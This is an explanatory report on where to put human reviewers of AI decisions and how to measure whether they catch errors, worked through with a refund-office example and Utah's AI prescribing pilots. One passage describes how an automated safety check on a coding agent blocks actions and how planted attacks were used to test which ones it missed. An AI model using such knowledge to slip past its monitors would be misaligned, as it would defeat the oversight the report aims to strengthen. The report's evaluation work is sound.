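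Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added a measure of the AI's uncertainty to learning to defer, a method in which an AI learns which cases to refer to a doctor. For one lung condition, this reduced the share of patients referred from 69% to 36% with no loss on a standard measure of accuracy. But they also report that in some tests the AI gave many patients a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, and a measure of uncertainty can't direct a doctor to those errors.

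One fault can cause many errors of this kind at once. If a broken connection fed the refund software blank purchase histories, the software might confidently treat every customer as new. A referral rule learned from last year's claims would then send the wrong cases to human reviewers. An office therefore has to check some confident decisions as well, and relearn the rule whenever the model or the mix of claims changes.

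Conditional delegation deals with some confident errors by using people's knowledge of the cases instead of the AI's confidence. In the experiment by Lai and colleagues, 240 online workers wrote keyword rules for moderating comments. A worker searched for a word, looked at how the model classified comments containing it, and added the word as a rule if the model seemed reliable on them. The system then reported a comment only if it contained one of those words and the model judged it toxic.

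The model made fewer false reports under these rules than alone. When its training data came from the same kind of comments, the combination outperformed either the model or the keyword rules alone. When the data came from elsewhere, the rules improved the model, but not enough to beat the keyword rules alone. People can therefore limit the damage from a bad model, but sometimes they would do better without it.

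In the refund office, a manager who knows that the software makes more mistakes on photographs of paper receipts could let it decide only claims with an electronic receipt, however high its confidence score on the others. This works for weaknesses that somebody has noticed, but people still have to handle the claims outside the rule. Lai and colleagues avoided this extra work by assuming, as many volunteer moderators do, that nobody would act on the comments outside the rules.

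### Planting errors for practice and feedback

Airports use a method called threat image projection to keep baggage screeners in practice. Software inserts an image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A message confirms that the threat was artificial if the screener reports it, or points it out if the screener misses it. Screeners therefore see threats far more often than passengers bring them, and learn immediately whether they caught each inserted one.

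Planting known errors in the work and telling reviewers which ones they missed might counter both the vigilance decrement and the tendency to miss errors when they are rare. Feedback helped Mackworth's observers, and reviewers otherwise seldom learn which errors they missed. Airports test screeners with artificial threats in this way. But detecting those threats does not prove that screeners catch more real ones, because airports don't know how many real threats get through.

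The refund office could do the same by seeding the review queue with known errors. Suppose it adds 200 wrong decisions a week to the 10,000 from the 1% model. There would then be 33 correct decisions for each wrong one instead of 99. A clerk who treats missed errors and false overrides as equally bad would need only a third as much evidence before objecting, and would probably catch more errors but also overturn more correct decisions. At the costs assumed earlier, clerks were likely to demand too much evidence, so lowering that threshold would help. At two minutes each, the seeded errors would take less than seven hours of the clerks' time a week.

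Training with planted errors would fail if clerks could recognise the planted cases, for instance because every false receipt came from the same shop. They might learn to find those cases without getting better at finding real errors. Practice on familiar forgeries may also do little to help them spot new kinds. The software has to remove each planted decision before it takes effect, or the office will send a real customer a refusal invented for training. The office can also use planted errors to measure the share of errors clerks catch, but then it has to keep some types out of the training.

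### Fewer decisions, with the means to make them well

A reviewer who faces hundreds of small requests could instead approve a plan or a group of similar cases. Claude Code users may read plans more closely than single actions, but Ghosh and colleagues found that people judged plans and drafts less accurately when there was an error to catch. Approving a plan also means relying on the agent to follow it.

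The refund software could group all refusals for mismatched dates and show the clerk the rule, the number of customers affected and a few complete files. A repeated mistake would be easier to notice there than in separate claims spread across ten clerks. However, a clerk who approved the group carelessly could refuse hundreds of valid claims. The design needs a test that compares how many errors remain after grouped review and after separate review.

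The evidence on whether more time helps reviewers is indirect. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who opened a source spent about twice as long on the question as people who didn't, and were right 60% of the time compared with 49%. But the researchers did not assign anyone extra time, so the people who took longer may have cared more about the answer. The maze experiment provides better evidence on incentives because it varied the payment for accuracy.

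Extra time helps only if reviewers have something to check the output against. Allegheny's hotline workers had the original records, while Cigna's doctors reportedly had none.

Mitchell and colleagues propose further changes for people who supervise AI agents. Software would interrupt them at important points and help them recover their understanding of what the agent is doing. Employers would rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise their own fatigue, and have them keep practising the underlying work. The proposals draw on research into attention and older kinds of automation, but they still need to be tested with people who supervise agents.

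Reviewers also need the power to stop the process when they find an error that will recur. Suppose the refund software starts misreading one shop's dates and wrongly refuses 100 claims a week. Clerks who catch 60% of these errors but can only correct one claim at a time will let 40 through every week. If a clerk who notices the pattern can suspend all refusals for that shop, the office can stop the errors on the first day, including those other clerks would have missed.

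## How can an organisation decide where to put people, and test whether they catch errors?

An organisation should decide where to put people by looking at each step of a process separately, because most processes mix steps that people check well with steps they can hardly check. Natarajan and colleagues sort tasks by how well defined they are. In their examples, forecasting shipping costs suits automation, with a manager correcting mistakes, while deciding what stock to buy suits a person who uses the AI's estimates.

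That is a useful start, but it doesn't settle whether a check will work. They also list the early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease as a task to automate. Finding anomalies in a brain scan may be well defined, but a doctor can wait years to learn whether an early diagnosis was right, and so has little chance of noticing that the AI is often wrong. Five questions about each step give a better guide:

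| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the person have evidence that the AI lacks? | The person should decide | That person's approval adds little unless errors are easy to see |
| Are errors visible on inspection? | Approval can work, or an automated check if a rule can describe the error | Get better evidence, or limit what the AI may do |
| Can the organisation find and undo a wrong action cheaply? | Let the action go ahead and check a sample afterwards | Check before the action, or forbid it |
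| Do cases arrive slowly enough for a person to examine each one? | A person can approve every case | Use an automated check on every case and people on a selected few |
| Do reviewers learn the outcome? | They can correct their own habits | Test them with known errors before relying on them |

It makes sense to ask first how easily a mistake can be undone, because that determines whether a check can wait. A wrong refusal is fairly easy to undo if the customer can reach someone and loses nothing in the meantime. A payment on a forged receipt is harder to undo, since the customer has no reason to report it.

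Managers can easily overlook the number of cases per hour, though it is simple to work out. Ten clerks who need three minutes a claim can examine 200 claims an hour. If 10,000 claims arrive evenly over a 35-hour week, about 286 arrive each hour, so the clerks must either hurry or let a queue build up.

Sometimes the answers rule out every kind of human check. An approval button would give false comfort if the organisation can't undo an action, the action's errors are hard to see and hundreds of cases arrive each hour. The organisation should then set a hard limit that prevents the AI from taking the action at all. For example, Anthropic designed the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To send them, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Auto mode also brings the user back if the check blocks three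 actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude can't make progress.

A limit is stronger if it doesn't depend on an AI recognising the forbidden action. For example, refund software that can't access the bank's form for adding a new account can't send money to a new account, even if a forged email causes it to try.

### The refund office, step by step

These questions lead to a mixed design for the refund office, with a different arrangement for each step.

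| Step | What decides it | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Match the receipt's date and amount to the form | A rule can describe the error, and thousands of claims arrive | Automated check on every claim |
| Pay a small claim with an electronic receipt | Each error is cheap | AI decides, and clerks check a random sample afterwards |
| Pay a large claim | The office would struggle to recover the money, but a clerk can compare the claim with the shop's records | A clerk approves before payment |
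| Refuse a claim as forged | A clerk can phone the shop and the customer | A clerk decides |
| Send money to an account the customer didn't pay from | The payment is final, and a clerk may not be able to spot the fraud | Hard limit |

The office could also cap the total the software can pay in a day. This would limit the loss if a fault affected every claim, though it wouldn't identify any wrong claims.

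At three minutes a claim, checking all 10,000 takes 500 hours a week, the full working time of just over 14 clerks. The office could spend the same hours like this:

| Work | Cases a week | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine claims that are large, doubtful or possibly forged | 1,500 | 12 | 300 |
| Hear customers who contest a refusal | 100 | 30 | 50 |
| Decide a random sample of claims afresh | 300 | 10 | 50 |
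| Examine seeded errors | 100 | 12 | 20 |
| Trace repeated errors and practise without AI | – | – | 80 |

To compare the designs, suppose that clerks with three minutes perform as before, catching 60% of the AI's errors and spoiling 3% of its correct decisions. Suppose also that the 1,500 selected claims contain 60% of the errors, and that 12 minutes and a telephone raise the catch rate to 85% without changing the false-override rate. Leaving out complaints and audits, the numbers of wrong decisions are:

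| Arrangement | AI errs on 10% of claims | AI errs on 1% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 1,000 | 100 |
| Three minutes on every claim | 670 | 337 |
| Twelve minutes on 1,500 claims | 517 | 92 |

With the weaker model, the concentrated design would do about as well as checking everything even if the extra time didn't help the clerks. If they still caught only 60% of the errors they saw, 667 wrong decisions would remain. The choice of claims matters more than the extra time. If the 1,500 selected claims contained less than about 43% of the errors, checking everything would be better even if the clerks caught 85% of the errors in those claims.

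With the better model, review under the concentrated design removes a net of only eight wrong decisions, so its value depends on the cost of the errors it prevents. At the earlier prices of $500 for an AI error, $40 for a false override and $30 for an hour's work, the concentrated design saves the office about $8,800 a week after paying for all 500 hours, compared with about $3,100 for checking every claim.

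All of these results depend on catch rates and false-override rates that the example simply assumes. A real office has to measure them.

### What an approval rate leaves out

If the refund clerks approved 97% of the AI's decisions, as Claude Code users do with requests about single actions, they would change 300 in every 10,000. Each of the following offices would report that figure:

| Office | AI's errors | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
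|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks change exactly the wrong decisions | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Clerks change 3% of decisions at random | 300 | 9 | 291 | 582 |
| Clerks make no false overrides but miss most errors of a weaker AI | 1,000 | 300 | 0 | 700 |

The approval rate can still be useful as a warning. If it jumps from 97% to 99.9% in a week when the model hasn't changed, the manager should find out whether the clerks have stopped reading. But the approval rate doesn't show which of the AI's decisions were wrong, and the manager needs to know that to test whether the clerks catch errors.

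### How many seeded errors does a test need?

To measure the catch rate with seeded errors, the office only has to count how many of them the clerks correct. The number needed for a given precision is

n = 1.96² × d(1 − d) / m²

Here d is the expected catch rate, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. For a catch rate of 60% and a margin of 10 percentage points, the result is 92.2, so the office needs 93 seeded errors. Halving the margin to five points raises the number of seeded errors needed to 369.

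The 100 weekly seeds in the refund design are therefore enough to measure the clerks as a group, but far too few to rank ten individual clerks, who would see about ten each. A clerk who catches five may be just as good as one who catches seven. Collecting 93 results for each clerk would take about nine weeks.

Comparing two ways of running the review takes more seeded errors than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 60% to 70%, the office needs roughly 350 seeded errors under each version. If a manager tries a new screen for a week and the catch rate rises by a few points, that is very weak evidence that the screen helps.

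The formula also assumes that the results are independent. Ninety-three copies of the same forged receipt would measure only how well clerks spot that receipt. The office should use many kinds of error and report results for the expensive kinds separately. If only one seed in 20 is a costly forgery, 93 seeds will include four or five of them, which is too few to estimate reliably how often clerks catch them.

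An organisation can plant copies of past mistakes to test its reviewers, but it knows only about the mistakes that a customer, clerk or auditor noticed. Those that nobody noticed are probably harder to see, so the measured catch rate is likely to be too high. Including new kinds of error helps, especially if someone outside the review team invents them.

An automated check needs the same precaution. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real programming work and see which ones auto mode missed. Anthropic used some of the attacks to strengthen the check, while Apollo kept others secret for a second test. On the secret set, the strengthened check caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Without the secret set, Anthropic could not have told whether the check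 had become better at recognising attacks in general or only the examples it was given.

### Blind second reviews

Seeded errors measure the catch rate but don't show how often the AI makes mistakes, or how often clerks overturn its correct decisions. To measure both, the office can pick finished claims at random and have another clerk decide each one from the original file, without seeing what the AI or the first clerk decided. If the answers differ, someone with more time and better evidence settles the case.

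Suppose such an audit finds no errors in 300 claims. If 1% of all decisions were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. The office can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims, so showing that the error rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 claims without an error.

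One error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The limit also holds only if the auditors recognise every error in their sample. If they miss one in five, finding no errors in 300 claims rules out only an error rate above about 1.25%. An auditor may be fooled by the same forged receipt as the first clerk, so some audits should include a call to the shop.

Auditors can find false overrides more efficiently by sampling only the decisions clerks changed, because clerks change few decisions and every false override is among them. With the 1% model, the clerks who check every claim change 357 decisions a week, 297 of them wrongly. Auditing a random 100 of the 357 would estimate the share of bad changes to within about seven percentage points. Auditors would have to decide these claims without knowing that a clerk had changed the decisions, so the office should mix them with claims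 where the clerk kept the model's decision.

A weekly audit of 300 claims can't detect a small decline, but it will quickly expose a serious fault. If a software update made 5% of unreviewed decisions wrong, the sample would contain about 15 errors. The audit could still miss a fault that affected only one shop, because a shop with 1% of the claims would contribute only about three to the sample. For hospitals, Schlicker and colleagues recommend tools that track changes in the mix of patients and in how common a condition is. The refund office could similarly track the refusal rate for each shop and type of receipt, and refer any sudden change to a person.

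### What would happen without the AI, or without the person?

The office also needs an unassisted baseline, which is the clerks' accuracy on claims they decide with the AI's answer hidden. This kind of test removes one part of a system to see how the results change. Natarajan and colleagues consider such tests useful for human in the loop and essential for AI in the loop.

Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight can count as successful if the person and the AI together either do better than the AI alone or do no worse than the person alone. In the heart-sound trial, participants did no better than the AI alone while it was reliable, so they failed the first test. As the AI deteriorated, they did better than it but worse than people working without its advice, so they passed the first test but failed the second.

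A manager who pays clerks to check an AI's work should use the first test, because a review step can pass the second test and still make a good AI's results worse, as happened with the fake hotel reviews.

Small differences take a large sample to detect. To have an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 8% from one of 6.7%, the office would need about 6,300 claims in each group and would have to establish the correct answer for every one. Using a smaller set with many more errors than usual takes less work, but clerks may behave differently when errors are common. As a compromise, the office could use the smaller set to compare designs, then check the chosen design with seeded errors at a realistic rate.

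Repeating the baseline test every few months would also show whether clerks are losing the ability to decide claims alone. The same clerks have to take it each time, and new clerks should take it before they start using the AI.

### Staged oversight in Utah

A prescribing pilot in Utah reduces human review in stages. Since October 5, 2026, an app from the company Nolla Health has prescribed treatments for mild to moderate acne to adults without an office visit. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the software can choose only from approved treatments, and the pilot excludes oral drugs and severe acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's plan for review:

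| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Two | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Three | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

The app can move to the next stage only if physicians agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions, no patient suffers a serious adverse event, and the state approves in writing. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

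Accounts of the plan differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would bring the total to about 600.

Acne creams are a sensible place to try later review. A patient can usually stop using a cream that irritates the skin, and errors seldom do lasting harm. KSL reports that patients have weekly check-ins and those who don't improve go to a clinician, so the company should learn about many treatments that fail.

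### What could 100 or 500 patients reveal?

Even if 100 patients meet the requirement of no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. With no serious events, that limit falls to 0.6% after 500 patients and 0.5% after 600. These limits would give little reassurance about a dangerous drug. For creams, most of the reassurance comes from doctors' earlier experience that they are safe and from the fixed list of treatments.

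Acne creams often take two or three months to show their full effect, so the first stage could end before anyone knows whether its patients improved.

Testing the 95% agreement target on only 100 prescriptions is similarly imprecise. If physicians' long-run rate of agreement with the AI were 92%, the AI would still meet the target in about 18% of such tests. If the rate were 96%, close to what the company reports from earlier cases, the AI would miss the target in about 21% of them. Using 500 cases would make both mistakes much less likely.

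The main problem with agreement is that the physicians review a prescription the AI has already written, so they may accept a treatment they would not have chosen themselves. A larger sample would not fix this. Using two physicians gives some protection if one is careless, but both start from the same suggestion. The company could ask one of them to choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. That would also show how often two physicians agree. If they agree on only 85% of patients when they judge separately, 95% agreement with the AI would suggest that it is influencing them.

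The first stage also won't show how well the physicians catch errors. If 4% of the prescriptions are wrong, they will see only about four errors. Even if they catch all four, their true catch rate could be as low as 47%. Adding 93 seeded errors would measure it to within about 10 points but nearly double the number of cases they have to read.

By the third stage, physicians reviewing a sample can find common errors but will probably miss rare ones. Suppose the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians review 100. An error that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions has about a 10% chance of appearing in a given month's sample. The pilot lasts a year and the first two stages take at least 12 weeks, so the third can last about nine months, which gives about a 59% chance of seeing such an error at least once. Reviewing every reported side effect makes it more likely that physicians will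 find errors that patients notice, but a patient treated for acne may not realise that the rash was something else.

Utah's earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, has larger review stages. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If none of the 1,250 had a serious event, the upper limit on the rate of serious events would be about 0.24%. The larger sample is appropriate because the drugs treat conditions such as high blood pressure and depression, where a wrong renewal could do more harm than the wrong acne cream.

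In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that Doctronic's AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That would fall short of the 95% target for the acne app. The figure doesn't show who was right in the other 9%, or how much the disagreements mattered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an earlier update, reports that Doctronic rated the risk each time its AI and clinicians disagreed, and that none of the reported cases rated above "minor-to-moderate". These ratings are more informative than an agreement rate alone, but the company supplied them and its own physicians did the reviews. The state has since begun an independent review.

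The acne pilot can be independently checked too, because the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets the company share data with state-vetted outside auditors. The agreement also forbids the company to disclaim liability in its terms of service for harm caused by the AI's outputs, so patients don't give up their claims by using the app.

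The published stages only describe how review becomes lighter. The results from the first 600 patients apply to the software version that treated them, and a new version could make different mistakes. An organisation that copies the plan should also decide in advance when to go back a stage, such as after a model update, a serious adverse event or a fall in agreement below the target.
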